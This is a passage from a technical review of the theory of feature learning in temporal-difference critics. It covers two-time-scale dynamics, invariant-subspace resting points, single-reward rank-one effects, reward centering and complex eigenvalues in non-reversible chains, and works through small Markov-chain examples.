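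Ollivier's *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) had already identified this error measure as a Dirichlet norm, which compares the gradients of two functions, and proved that approximate TD descends it when the policy is reversible. For fixed features, *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that TD learning of a linear readout converges with probability one on reversible chains even when the training data are off-policy. Without reversibility, off-policy TD learning can diverge.

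The result that E falls, though, shows little about the features. E depends only on the product ΦW, so it can be the same for a critic whose single feature is V^π and one whose features are the eigenvectors. Tang and Munos give the single-feature critic as an example before turning to the features. They also leave open whether E reaches its lowest possible value or settles above it.

### A readout that keeps up

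To say anything about Φ alone, both papers make the same simplification. They let the readout learn so much faster than the features that, at every moment, it has already reached its TD solution for the features as they currently stand:

W_Φ = (ΦᵀKΦ)^(-1)ΦᵀDR.

This is the two-time-scale limit. Only Φ remains to be followed through time. Since the readout has stopped moving, dW/dt = 0, and the second coupled equation becomes

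ΦᵀΔ = 0.

The weighted TD errors are orthogonal to every feature, and most of what follows comes from this one condition.

In the three-state row with a reward of 1 on the right, a critic whose features are the top two eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), has a solved readout of (3.33, −0.91). Its predictions are 2.42, 3.33 and 4.24, and its expected TD errors are 0.17, −0.33 and 0.17. These errors are a multiple of the third eigenvector, (1, −2, 1), which is orthogonal to both features. The features then move along the errors, the first in proportion to 3.33 and the second in proportion to −0.91, so both pick up some of the third eigenvector. The features of a critic that predicts only this reward would therefore move away from the top two eigenvectors even if they started there, which is why a single reward needs separate treatment.

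The limit is an idealisation, since no finite pair of learning rates reproduces it exactly. But Tang and Munos point to a deep-learning method with the same structure, in which Levine and colleagues (2017) fitted the last layer of a Deep Q-Network by least squares and trained the layers below by gradient descent.

### Features that rotate and do not collapse

The entries of ΦᵀΦ are the inner products between features, with the squared lengths on the diagonal. The papers call this matrix the covariance, although they don't subtract any means. Tang and Munos prove that it stays constant in the two-time-scale limit, and the argument takes one line. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) plus its transpose, and

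Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = η_Φ ΦᵀΔWᵀ = 0.

The features keep their lengths and the angles between them, so they move like a rigid frame turning in the space of all functions on the states. They therefore cannot collapse, as they could with frozen heads. This result does not require reversible dynamics or many rewards, but it gives no information about where the frame turns.

The argument comes from work on a related kind of training, in which networks predict their own features at the next state, with no reward involved. Features that are zero everywhere would make these predictions perfect, so it was unclear why such networks learn anything. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) attributed the learning to two conditions, a predictor that is always optimal for the current features and a stop-gradient on the target. In their simulations on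 random environments, two initially orthogonal features stayed nearly orthogonal when both conditions held, but began to align when the researchers either let gradients flow into the target or added noise to the predictor. *TD-JEPA* (2025) extends the result to a method that learns two representations at once from TD-style predictions. In that setting, both covariance matrices stay constant if the predictors learn faster than the representations.

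At ordinary learning rates the covariance does change, and the coupled equations determine by how much. Differentiating ΦᵀΦ/η_Φ and WWᵀ/η_W gives the same expression, ΦᵀΔWᵀ plus its transpose, so the difference

ΦᵀΦ/η_Φ − WWᵀ/η_W

never changes. If the readout learns a hundred times faster than the features, ΦᵀΦ changes by a hundredth as much as WWᵀ does. With equal rates the two changes are the same size. In a critic whose readout starts at zero, ΦᵀΦ equals its starting value plus a multiple of WWᵀ, so in this model the features cannot collapse even without a fast readout. They do, however, grow in the directions that the readout uses, which the two-time-scale limit leaves out.

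### Principal component analysis

Tang and Munos measure how much the features capture of the environment's dynamics by

f(Φ) = Tr(ΦᵀΨΦ),

where Ψ is again the successor representation. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, looks for the few perpendicular directions that account for most of the variance in a dataset. It does this by maximising the same kind of trace, with the data's covariance matrix in place of Ψ. If P^π is symmetric and the features are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of unit length, f is largest when they span the top eigenvectors. In the three-state row at γ = 0.9, two features can span three different pairs of eigenvectors:

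| Span of the two features | f |
|---|---|
| constant and slope | 11.82 |
| constant and third | 10.69 |
| slope and third | 2.51 |

Their theorem assumes that the readout is at its TD solution, P^π is symmetric, and RRᵀ = I. Under these conditions, f never decreases, and it strictly increases while the features are changing. (The published statement calls f "non-increasing", but the accompanying inequality, df/dt ≥ 0, and the proof both show that it is non-decreasing.) The covariance stays constant, so features that start orthonormal remain orthonormal, and training then gradually performs a principal component analysis of Ψ.

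The condition RRᵀ = I means that the rewards together weight all directions in the space of functions on the states equally. It requires at least as many reward columns as states, so a single reward cannot satisfy it when there is more than one state. One exact solution is R = I, the cumulants of the successor representation. Tang and Munos use the law of large numbers to show that enough independent random rewards satisfy the condition approximately. Without it, they find no guarantee that f rises, even for symmetric dynamics.

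Under frozen heads, random cumulants only tilted the features toward the top eigenvectors, because they reached the features through random fixed weights. With readouts that adapt, the randomness of the weights no longer matters. For orthonormal features, equal weight on all states and RRᵀ = I, the feature equation simplifies to

dΦ/dt = c(I − ΦΦᵀ)P^πΦM,

where c is a positive number and M is a positive definite matrix that only mixes the features among themselves. The factor I − ΦΦᵀ removes from P^πΦ whatever the features can already express, and the features then move toward what is left.

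A single feature on the three-state row might start at (1.1, 0.1, −0.9), which is the slope plus a tenth of the constant. Its expected values one step ahead are then (0.6, 0.1, −0.4), which is half the slope plus the same tenth of the constant. The constant has doubled relative to the slope, so the feature turns toward the constant. If the feature had started as the slope plus a tenth of the third eigenvector, it would have turned back toward the slope.

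The proof that f rises is easiest to follow for a single feature φ of unit length. Up to a positive factor, df/dt is then

φᵀΨφ − 1/(φᵀΨ^(-1)φ),

which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps from going below zero. If φ contains the constant and the slope in equal measure, the first term is the average of 10 and 1.82, or 5.91. The second is the reciprocal of the average of 0.1 and 0.55, or 3.08. The gap closes only when φ is an eigenvector, and then φ has stopped moving. For several features, Tang and Munos write the gap as the squared length of what a projection leaves over, which again cannot be negative.

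A rise in f, even to a high value, does not establish that a critic has learned the layout. In the table above, the constant eigenvector supplies 10 of the maximum 11.82. Features that span the constant and third eigenvectors reach 90% of the maximum but contain none of the slope, which encodes position.

Training can also raise the objective without reaching its maximum. Tang and colleagues show this for self-predictive learning on a two-state chain that switches state with probability 0.9, whose second eigenvalue is −0.8. A single feature that starts near the bottom eigenvector never reaches the top one. They describe it as settling at a point that is not an eigenvector, but their objective is zero at such resting points. Since the objective starts above zero and never falls, the feature must settle on the bottom eigenvector. This happens because self-predictive learning ranks eigenvectors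 by the square of the eigenvalue, and −0.8 squared is large enough to make the bottom eigenvector a local maximum. TD learning ranks them by the eigenvalue itself, so it does not have this local maximum, but that does not settle what other resting points it has.

### Resting points and their stability

Le Lan and colleagues answer this question for arbitrary cumulants and any weighting of the states. Let D now contain whatever weights the training data give to the states. At a critical point, neither the readout nor the features move. For the features, this means ΔWᵀ = 0, which rearranges to

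ΦWWᵀ = ΨRWᵀ.

At its TD solution, Wᵀ equals RᵀDΦ times an invertible matrix. Substituting this on both sides, next to ΦW on the left and ΨR on the right, and cancelling the invertible matrix gives

ΦWRᵀDΦ = ΨRRᵀDΦ.

The left-hand side is a combination of the features, so the right-hand side must be one as well. Therefore, at every critical point where the features are linearly independent, ΨRRᵀD maps their span into itself, which makes that span an invariant subspace of the matrix.

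This matrix depends on the dynamics through Ψ, the rewards through RRᵀ and the training distribution through D, so the environment's layout alone does not determine it. With identity cumulants (R = I) and equal weights, the rewards and training distribution drop out, and the critical subspaces are the invariant subspaces of Ψ, which are also those of P^π. Tang and Munos reach the same description of the critical points under their own conditions.

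Weighting the states equally affects which features are resting points. In the row where the walker steps right with probability 3/4, it spends 9/13 of its time in the right-hand state. With identity cumulants, equal weighting and γ = 0.9, the constant vector is a resting point for a single feature. If the training data instead follow the walker's visits, the constant vector is no longer a resting point, and the leading resting point is proportional to (0.89, 1, 1.12). This feature is larger in the states the walker visits more often, even though the cumulants favour no state.

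A large environment has a great many invariant subspaces. If P^π has 50 distinct real eigenvalues, any three of its eigenvectors span one, which makes 19,600 possible resting places for three features. Features that sit exactly on the slope and the third eigenvector of the three-state row stay there and never acquire the constant. The main theorem of Le Lan and colleagues is about which of these places can hold the features when something disturbs them. They assume that

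- each state has equal weight and R = I;
- P^π is real-diagonalisable, meaning that it has a full set of real eigenvectors;
- the readout is always at its TD solution;
- the d-th largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, where d is the number of features.

Then every invariant subspace of dimension d is a critical point, and every one spanned by eigenvectors other than the top d is unstable.

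To prove instability, they look for one small disturbance that grows. If the features do not span the top d eigenvectors, they must contain some eigenvector with a lower eigenvalue λ_j and lack some eigenvector with a higher eigenvalue λ_i. The disturbance adds a little of the missing eigenvector to the features. For symmetric dynamics and orthonormal features, it grows at a rate proportional to

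γ(λ_i − λ_j)/(1 − γλ_j)².

When the features of the three-state row span the constant and the third eigenvector, a small slope component grows at rate 0.43 in these units and gradually replaces the third eigenvector.

The denominator matters in larger environments. With ten features on the row of 100 states at γ = 0.9, frozen heads were very slow to separate the tenth eigenvector from the eleventh. With a solved readout, the tenth displaces the eleventh at rate 0.40, almost as fast as in the small example. The readout places large weights on slow features, which makes them learn faster. Close eigenvalues therefore slow the separation less than they do in the theory for frozen heads.

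This theorem proves that the alternatives are unstable, but not that the features converge to the top subspace. The features could in principle cycle forever, grow without bound or, from exceptional starting points, converge to an unstable equilibrium. The paper's introduction states that the features converge and cites the theorem, but the more careful discussion after the theorem is more reliable. There, Le Lan and colleagues write that the theorem "takes a step toward establishing" that TD learning, with probability one, either converges to a top subspace or diverges.

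Together, the two papers come much closer to establishing the full claim for symmetric dynamics with distinct eigenvalues. The constant covariance keeps orthonormal features from growing or shrinking. The features cannot cycle, because f increases whenever they move, and every stationary subspace except the top one is unstable. Standard results about such flows then imply convergence to the top eigenvectors from almost every starting point, although neither paper includes this step. There is no such argument for asymmetric dynamics, and the features may never converge when the eigenvalues are complex. The choice of TD also affects the result in the asymmetric case, since Monte Carlo training on the same tasks leads to the top left singular vectors of Ψ instead.

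### The assumptions, and an ordinary deep critic

The table lists what each result requires. "Eigenvector resting points" refers to the result that the features can rest only on invariant subspaces of P^π.

| Assumption | Results that need it | Does an ordinary deep critic meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are linear in the features | All | Yes, if the features are the last hidden layer |
| Tiny steps along the average update | All | Roughly, with a small step size and large batches |
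| Tabular features, so each state's features move independently | All | No, states share weights |
| A fixed policy | All | Only while evaluating a policy that no longer changes |
| States weighted by the policy's own long-run visits | Falling E | Not when training on stored data from older policies |
| States weighted equally | Eigenvector resting points, instability, rising f | No |
| Reversible dynamics | Falling E | Seldom |
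| Symmetric P^π | Rising f | Seldom |
| Real-diagonalisable P^π with a gap after the d-th eigenvalue | Instability | Not in general |
| Invertible ΦᵀKΦ | All results with a solved readout | Usually, if no feature is redundant and the data are on-policy |
| Readout always at its TD solution | Constant covariance, rising f, instability | No |
| Many cumulants, with RRᵀ = I | Eigenvector resting points, rising f, instability | Not with one reward; partly with many auxiliary tasks |
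| Orthonormal features at the start | Reading rising f as principal component analysis | Roughly, up to scale, for random features and many states |

The general form of the resting-point result, with ΨRRᵀD, does not require equal weighting or special cumulants. When P^π is symmetric, all states are visited equally often in the long run, so Tang and Munos do not have to assume equal weighting separately.

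For someone interpreting a critic, the condition on the cumulants matters most because it makes the resting points independent of the reward. The other conditions mostly affect whether and how the features reach those points. A standard critic is far from meeting the cumulant condition because it predicts only one reward, so its RRᵀ has rank one. Adding auxiliary tasks brings it closer, but an exact match would take as many tasks as there are states, which is infeasible for an environment observed through images.

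The assumption of a solved readout also matches practice poorly. Tang and Munos trained Deep Q-Networks on Atari games with extra heads that predicted the values of random rewards, and used one learning rate for the whole network. A higher rate for the heads should have brought the agents closer to the theory, but it usually made performance worse. Tang and Munos explain that the heads then did much of the learning, which left less training signal for the layers below. They leave this gap between theory and practice to future work.

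Work on self-predictive learning has loosened the symmetry condition somewhat. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a symmetric transition matrix for every action "a strong and impractical assumption". Following Tang and colleagues, it replaces symmetry with the weaker requirement that the matrix's columns, as well as its rows, sum to 1, and uses an algorithm that predicts both backward and forward in time. This extension doesn't apply directly to an ordinary TD critic, which has no backward prediction. The same paper also makes explicit that the optimal features change with the policy. While an agent is still improving, the top eigenvectors of P^π keep changing.

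Le Lan and colleagues identify the tabular assumption as the main one left to remove. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove both it and the solved readout, but only for a very particular family of environments. They analyse two-layer networks of finite width that update features and readout at the same time, with one gradient step for each refresh of the target. In the environments they construct, the expected TD target is always a constant plus a quadratic function of the observation. They prove that a single informative update makes the hidden features more aligned with that quadratic function. They also prove that useful features can be learned at an earlier stage of an episode, which has no reward of its own, from a half-trained estimate at a later stage. But rewards and transitions in their construction depend on the current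 observation through the same hidden quadratic functions, so the learned features are useful for predicting both. The theorem therefore cannot distinguish features that represent the environment's transitions from features that represent only its reward.

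## Theory of what the reward contributes

Most critics predict a single reward, and their resting points look nothing like those in the many-reward theorem. Le Lan and colleagues do not treat this case separately, but it follows from their general condition in a few lines. Features can rest only where their span is an invariant subspace of ΨRRᵀD. With one reward, R shrinks to the column r, and since Ψr = V^π,

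ΨrrᵀD = V^π(Dr)ᵀ.

If all n states have equal weight, this is V^πrᵀ/n.

The matrix has rank one. It maps any function on the states to a multiple of V^π, and the multiple is that function's weighted overlap with the reward. A feature space is therefore invariant exactly when it contains V^π or when no function in it overlaps with the reward.

If the features have no overlap with the reward, the solved readout is zero and the critic predicts zero everywhere. When the reward sits in a single state, this happens only if every feature is zero in that state. For example, on the three-state row with the reward in the middle, a critic whose only feature is the slope (1, 0, −1) keeps that feature and learns nothing. When the dynamics are reversible, such resting points are unstable. Predicting zero gives the highest E that a solved readout allows, so any disturbance that creates overlap lowers E,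 and E never rises again. At every other resting point, V^π lies in the span of the features and the predictions are exact.

Tang and Munos leave open whether E reaches its lowest possible value. It does when there is a single reward, the dynamics are reversible, the readout is solved, and the features overlap with the reward at the start. The constant covariance keeps the features from collapsing or growing without bound, and every resting point with a lower E than the trivial ones has E = 0.

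The reward therefore fixes one direction here, although it drops out of the resting points when there are enough cumulants. The theory determines little about the other directions. With three features and 50 states, the features span a three-dimensional subspace of a 50-dimensional space, which takes 141 numbers to specify. Requiring the subspace to contain V^π fixes 47 of them and leaves 94 free. With identity cumulants and 50 distinct real eigenvalues, by contrast, there were 19,600 separate candidate subspaces, only one of which could be stable.

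Adding a few predictions does little to change this. With T cumulants, any feature space that contains all T value functions is a resting point, whatever else it contains. A critic with one output per action needs only one direction per action to be exact. The network that Le Lan and colleagues use for Mountain Car has 256 units in its last hidden layer and chooses among three actions, so exact action values would fix at most three of the 256 directions.

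The choice of learning rule also matters less with one reward. With many cumulants, TD, Monte Carlo and residual-gradient training (which differentiates through the target as well as the estimate) generally lead to different features. If we substitute a single reward r into the formulas that Le Lan and colleagues derive for the three methods, they all give the same direction, V^π.

### What fills the other directions

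The simplest stationary point is a critic whose only feature is V^π. In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) call this solution trivial and unsatisfying as a representation, because they want features to serve a broader goal, such as control or transfer. Tang and Munos add that such a feature is specialised to its reward and captures no general information about P^π. They suggest that the reward may keep the features from learning about the transitions alone, which would explain why they cannot guarantee that f, their measure of how much of the dynamics the features capture, rises for an arbitrary reward.

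A critic with more features can represent both V^π and something else, which depends on the initial features. For example, two features of unit length might start at the constant and the third eigenvector of the three-state row, with the reward on the right, γ = 0.9 and a solved readout. Training tilts the plane they span by about 12.5 degrees, until it contains V^π. The errors are then zero, so the features stop changing. Only 5% of the slope's squared length lies in the final plane. With identity cumulants, even a tiny slope component would have grown until it replaced the third eigenvector.

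If the features start instead at the constant and the slope, their plane tilts by less than 3 degrees before it contains V^π. Both critics predict every value correctly. After training, the second critic's features match the top two eigenvectors almost perfectly, but they matched slightly better before training. Tests for spectral features therefore need to compare the trained network with the same network at initialisation.

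The size of the starting weights matters too. At equal learning rates, ΦᵀΦ − wwᵀ never changes. If features and readout both start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, so ΦᵀΦ ends up nearly equal to wwᵀ, which has rank one. All the features must then be nearly proportional to one another, and since Φw = V^π once the predictions are exact,

Φ ≈ V^πwᵀ/‖w‖².

The expected solution is then the trivial one, in which every feature is a multiple of the value function. Features that are larger at initialization keep more of their random structure.

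Before the agent has found any reward, r = 0 and the rank-one matrix vanishes, so every feature space is a fixed point. A solved readout is zero from the start, and the features never move. With many frozen heads, by contrast, zero reward gave the cleanest convergence to the top eigenvectors. Lyle warns of the same problem at ordinary learning rates. When rewards are sparse, a critic can fit its near-zero targets by shrinking the readout, which effectively stops the features from changing.

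### The value function as a filtered reward

A single-reward critic still learns something about the layout, because the one direction it has to learn, V^π, depends on the transitions. In Mahadevan and Maggioni's formula, V^π is the reward with each eigenvector's component multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ), so a spike of reward in one state also raises the values of the states that lead to it.

The next table shows how this filter changes a reward of 1 on the right-hand state of the row. The shares are fractions of squared length.

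| Eigenvector | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Share of r | Share of V^π at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 10 | 100 | 33% | 95.1% |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.82 | 1.98 | 50% | 4.7% |
| (1, −2, 1) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 17% | 0.2% |

The result is the familiar V^π of about (2.54, 3.10, 4.36), which looks much smoother than the reward it came from. But nearly all of that smoothness comes from the constant vector, which has the same value in every state. Among the eigenvectors that do distinguish states, the slope's weight is only 2.6 times the third eigenvector's. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the constant vector's weight by ten but increases this ratio only to 3.0.

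Even so, the filter is not negligible. With the constant removed, the slope makes up 75% of the reward's squared length and 95% of the value function's. The filter has a stronger effect in larger environments. On the row of 100 states, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector gets about 19 times the weight of the most jagged one at γ = 0.9, and about 190 times at γ = 0.99. But the weights fall off gradually. At γ = 0.9, fifteen non-constant eigenvectors have at least half the constant's weight, and at γ = 0.99 four do. The value function blends all the eigenvectors in proportions that depend on where the reward lies.

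The components of a blend cannot be recovered from a single blend. When the reward is in the middle of the three-state row, the two ends have the same value although they are as far apart as possible. An interpreter can use a feature equal to V^π to estimate roughly how soon the agent will reach reward from a state, but in this case cannot use it to determine which side the reward is on.

### The constant offset

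*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits the discounted value function into a large constant, r(π)/(1 − γ), where r(π) is the average reward per step, and a remainder that depends on the state. Its example is a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 on one of its steps, so the average reward is 1. As γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the value of the state just before the reward rises from 6.15 to 101.01. With the constant subtracted, it only falls from 1.15 to 1.01.

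This offset is the value function's component along the constant eigenvector. In the row with the reward on the right, the average reward is 1/3 and the offset is 3.33, which is the earlier coefficient.

Naik and colleagues propose estimating the average reward and subtracting it from every reward, so that the critic mainly represents differences between states. They report that this performs much better on continuing tasks, which never end, and that the benefit grows as γ approaches 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applies the correction to deep agents, where a TD-based version removes a significant portion of the offset.

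The offset can make a comparison between features and eigenvectors very misleading. If a critic of the three-state row has the single feature V^π, its subspace distance from the top eigenvector, by the measure that Le Lan and colleagues use, is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0006 at γ = 0.99. This looks like strong support for the spectral theory. But subtracting 1/3 from the reward in every state removes the constant part of V^π and raises the distance to 1, without changing the agent's task or the differences in value between states.

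With more features, the effect is weaker but still there. Three features whose span includes the constant automatically share one direction with the top three eigenvectors, which alone reduces the distance from 1 to 0.67. A fairer test would remove the constant component from both sets before comparing them. The same caution applies to Lyle and colleagues' smooth Mountain Car value function, because the smoothest eigenvector is the constant.

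### Reward inside the transition operator

Even a critic that met every condition of the many-reward theorem would learn the eigenvectors of P^π, which depend indirectly on the reward because the reward has shaped the agent's policy. Its features would describe where this agent goes and the routes it takes.

The effect is strongest when the reward lies at a goal that ends the episode. The usual way to model such a goal is an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. Make the right-hand state absorbing, and let the agent step right with probability p and left otherwise, staying put if it runs into the left end. The rows of P^π are then

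- left: (1 − p, p, 0)
- middle: (1 − p, 0, p)
- right: (0, 0, 1)

The constant vector is still an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For any other eigenvector u, the last row gives u(goal) = λu(goal), so u is zero at the goal when λ is not 1.

| Dynamics | Second eigenvalue and eigenvector | Third eigenvalue and eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| no absorbing goal, p = 0.5 | 0.50, (1, 0, −1) | −0.50, (1, −2, 1) |
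| absorbing goal, p = 0.5 | 0.81, (1, 0.62, 0) | −0.31, (1, −1.62, 0) |
| absorbing goal, p = 0.9 | 0.35, (1, 0.28, 0) | −0.25, (1, −0.39, 0) |
| absorbing goal, p = 1 | 0, (1, 0, 0) | 0, no further eigenvector |

The goal can now be identified as the state where every non-constant eigenvector is zero, even though the walls have not changed and the calculation uses no reward vector. After many steps, the chance that an agent has still not reached the goal is proportional to its starting state's entry in the second eigenvector, (1, 0.62, 0). Each further step multiplies that chance by the eigenvalue, 0.81. As the policy improves, the eigenvalue drops and the eigenvector concentrates in the state farthest from the goal.

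This blurs the distinction between features of layout and features of reward. If the agent earns 1 for entering the goal, with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values of the left and middle states are 0.65 and 0.79. The value rises toward the goal and the second eigenvector falls, so both sort the states by distance from the goal. The same is true of a row of any length with the goal at one end. An interpreter who finds such a feature cannot tell from its shape alone whether the reward or the dynamics produced it. Moving the reward while holding the policy and the absorbing state fixed would separate the two explanations, because it would change V^π but not the eigenvectors.

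Code for episodic tasks commonly sets the value after the goal to zero instead of storing it, which is equivalent to deleting the goal's row and column from P^π. The constant vector is then no longer an eigenvector, and (1, 0.62) becomes the top eigenvector. The constant offset is therefore mainly a problem in continuing tasks and in episodes so long that the agent seldom reaches the end.

While the agent is still learning, the target also changes. In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) describe training as a sequence of prediction problems, because each improvement in the policy changes both the states the agent visits and their values. They argue that deep agents overfit their features to the current value function, so the span of those features is too narrow to represent the next one. The rank-one result is consistent with this concern, because once the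 policy has changed, only the new V^π has to be in the span, and no term in the equations keeps the old one there.

Lyle's thesis includes a small test of which features remain useful along such a sequence. Lyle ran policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it, on a stochastic chain. For each policy, Lyle computed four eigenvectors of P^π and four left singular vectors of Ψ, and measured the angle between each set and the value functions of all the policies. The singular vectors generally transferred better than the eigenvectors or random features. Adding the current V^π to the eigenvectors improved them considerably, and for the next policy, the eigenvectors with V^π did better than the singular vectors with V^π. Lyle concludes that learning objectives based on transitions alone may be suboptimal for representing the value functions an agent will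 need. In this example, at least, a feature that encodes the reward is also useful for policies other than the one it came from.

Greedier policies also widen the gap between eigenvectors and singular vectors. As Le Lan and colleagues made the policy in a four-state room greedier, the top left and right singular vectors of Ψ grew further apart. The top eigenvector also increasingly outperformed the top singular vector when each was used as a single feature for evaluating random rewards with TD.

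In the last row of the table, the policy is greedy (p = 1) and the agent walks straight to the goal. Both remaining eigenvalues are 0 and share a single eigenvector, so P^π no longer has the full set of eigenvectors that the instability theorem requires. If the environment instead returns the agent to the left-hand state after each success, the agent cycles through three states under the same policy, and two of the three eigenvalues are complex.

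## Theory for non-reversible dynamics and complex eigenvalues

Reversibility requires the agent to cross between any two states equally often in both directions in the long run. An agent that repeatedly walks to its goal and then jumps back to the start violates this condition, because it never jumps from the start to the goal. So does any agent that keeps making a move it cannot undo in one step, such as falling off a ledge and having to climb back by a ladder, or eating a berry that later regrows. An agent that habitually circles an obstacle clockwise also follows a non-reversible chain, even if it could reverse every step.

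Complex eigenvalues require a circuit of at least three states that the agent travels more often in one direction than in the other. If an agent on a ring of three states steps clockwise with probability p and counterclockwise otherwise, P^π has eigenvalues 1 and −1/2 ± 0.87(2p − 1)i, so two of them are complex unless p = 1/2. One-way moves without such a circuit do not produce complex eigenvalues. If the agent can move down but never back up, numbering the states from top to bottom makes P^π triangular. Its eigenvalues are then its diagonal entries, which are real, although it may lack a full set of eigenvectors.

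These eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs because P^π is real. Write one eigenvector as u = a + ib and its eigenvalue as λ = α + iβ. Separating the real and imaginary parts of P^πu = λu gives

P^πa = αa − βb and P^πb = βa + αb.

No combination of a and b with real weights is an eigenvector, including a and b themselves. P^π maps the plane they span into itself but moves every line within it. Multiplying u by any complex number of length 1 gives an equally valid eigenvector with different real and imaginary parts, so a heat map of a shows an arbitrary member of a continuous family of possible real parts. Seabrook and Wiskott know of only one study that plots eigenvectors of the successor representation without assuming reversibility, and it plots only the real parts.

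### The three-state cycle

Le Lan and colleagues show what this does to learned features with an agent that always moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The transition operator has the rows

- state 1: (0, 1, 0)
- state 2: (0, 0, 1)
- state 3: (1, 0, 0)

and the eigenvalues 1 and exp(±2πi/3), or −1/2 ± 0.87i. The constant vector belongs to the eigenvalue 1. The complex pair belongs to the plane of all functions whose entries sum to zero, which P^π turns by 120 degrees at each step.

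Two features can stay fixed only if their span is an invariant subspace of P^π. A two-dimensional space that contains the constant vector also contains exactly one line of the sum-zero plane, and P^π rotates that line out of the space, so the space isn't invariant. Le Lan and colleagues define the top d-dimensional subspace only when the d-th eigenvalue has a strictly larger real part than the next. Here the second and third eigenvalues have the same real part, so there is no top two-dimensional subspace.

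With a frozen readout, the rotation dies out. At γ = 0.9, the part of the value error in the sum-zero plane follows the complex rate

1 − γλ = 1.45 ∓ 0.78i.

The rotating part shrinks at rate 1.45 while turning at 0.78 radians per unit time. A full turn takes 8.1 units. By then, the rotating part has shrunk to less than a hundred-thousandth of its initial size, and the constant part to 45%. The damping is weaker in a long loop with a discount near 1. On a loop of 100 states at γ = 0.99, the slowest-decaying rotating part still has 30% of its initial size after a full turn.

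With many frozen heads and no reward, the span of two features on the three-state cycle never converges, because the combination of the features that cancels their constant component keeps rotating as it shrinks. A subspace distance would measure the rotation but not the shrinking.

When the readout adapts instantly, the rotation persists at full size. Suppose the critic has identity cumulants, and its two orthonormal features are the constant and a vector v in the sum-zero plane. The features keep their lengths, as the constant-covariance result requires, and v turns at a speed of γβ/(1 − γα)², which is 0.37 radians per unit time in the units of the earlier instability rates. The sum-zero plane is an unstable equilibrium for two features, because a small constant component grows at rate 0.50. From every other starting point, the features acquire the constant and then rotate indefinitely.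 They are still turning during the last steps of gradient descent, from which Le Lan and colleagues plot the subspaces.

Splitting a complex pair may matter very little in a critic with many features. On a loop of 100 states, the complex pairs are waves that fit once, twice, three times and so on around the loop, and shorter waves have smaller real parts. Three features can settle on the constant and the longest wave's pair. With four features, only the fourth direction keeps rotating, in the plane of the next pair. The cutoff can split only one pair, so with 256 features on a longer loop of the same kind, at most one direction would fail to settle. The three-state example shows that convergence can fail, but the failure would usually be smaller than in that example.

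### Value prediction from turning features

Le Lan and colleagues also prove that the rotation does not harm value prediction on average. If one freezes the features of the three-state cycle and uses TD to learn a new readout for a randomly drawn reward, the expected squared error is the same at every stage of the rotation. They explain that the readout turns with the features and compensates for their motion.

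Random rewards have no preferred angle, so the error averaged over them stays constant as v turns, but the error for any one reward changes. With a reward of 1 in state 3 and γ = 0.9, the true values are 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. The predictions are exact when v lines up with the differences between these values and their mean. At the worst angle of v, the squared errors over the three states add up to 0.32, more than the 0.25 from predicting the mean, 3.33, in every state. Averaged over a full turn of v, the sum is 0.16.

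Someone examining this critic at two points in training could therefore find the same average accuracy but a different second feature. Neither feature would be an eigenvector or more correct than the other, so good value predictions are not evidence that the features have a stable spectral interpretation.

A critic trained on a single reward avoids the perpetual rotation. Its features stop changing when their span contains V^π, which is a real vector even when the eigenvalues are complex. If the data are on-policy and the readout is nonzero, such a fixed point attracts nearby features even under non-reversible dynamics, because the symmetric part of D(I − γP^π) is still positive definite, where D is the diagonal matrix of visit frequencies. Errors may oscillate as they decay to zero. The features of a single-reward critic are therefore more likely to converge than those of a critic trained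 on many cumulants.

### What an interpreter can compute instead

Without real eigenvectors, an interpreter needs something else to compare the features with. There are four main candidates, two of which give the same result for a cycle and its reverse.

| What to compute | Result on the three-state cycle at γ = 0.9 | Does reversing the cycle change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real invariant subspaces | The constant, and the sum-zero plane | Not the spaces, only the direction in which P^π turns the plane |
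| Real Schur form | The constant, then any orthonormal basis of the plane | Only the 2-by-2 block that records the turn |
| Left singular vectors of Ψ | The constant, then any orthonormal basis of the plane, with singular values 10, 0.61 and 0.61 | No |
| Eigenvectors of the symmetrised chain | The constant, then any orthonormal basis of the plane, with eigenvalues 1, −1/2 and −1/2 | No |

Real invariant subspaces follow the theorems most closely. They keep each complex pair together, and the pair's eigenvalue gives the speed and damping of the circulation. However, the interpreter can't examine the two functions in a pair separately and must choose a number of dimensions that doesn't split any pair.

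Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a more convenient basis for the same subspaces. The Schur decomposition writes P^π as URU^(-1), where R is upper triangular and the columns of U are orthonormal. For every k, the first k columns of U span an invariant subspace. Complex eigenvalues make these columns complex, but a real version of the decomposition keeps each conjugate pair as a 2-by-2 block on the diagonal of R. When the chain is reversible and the data follow the policy, the Schur basis coincides with proto-value functions.

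Making the vectors orthogonal changes their shape. In the earlier row with an absorbing goal at the right-hand end and p = 0.5, the second eigenvector was (1, 0.62, 0), with its zero at the goal. Removing the constant part gives the corresponding Schur vector, which is proportional to (0.46, 0.08, −0.54). Together with the constant vector it spans the same space as before, but it is no longer zero at the goal.

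The Schur basis is also hard to estimate. In a four-room grid, Ghosh and Bellemare needed about ten times as many sampled transitions for it as for singular vectors or a symmetrised decomposition, because small errors in an asymmetric matrix can change its eigenspaces greatly. An interpreter who has only an agent's trajectories faces the same difficulty, so a large subspace distance may reflect a poor estimate of P^π rather than a property of the critic.

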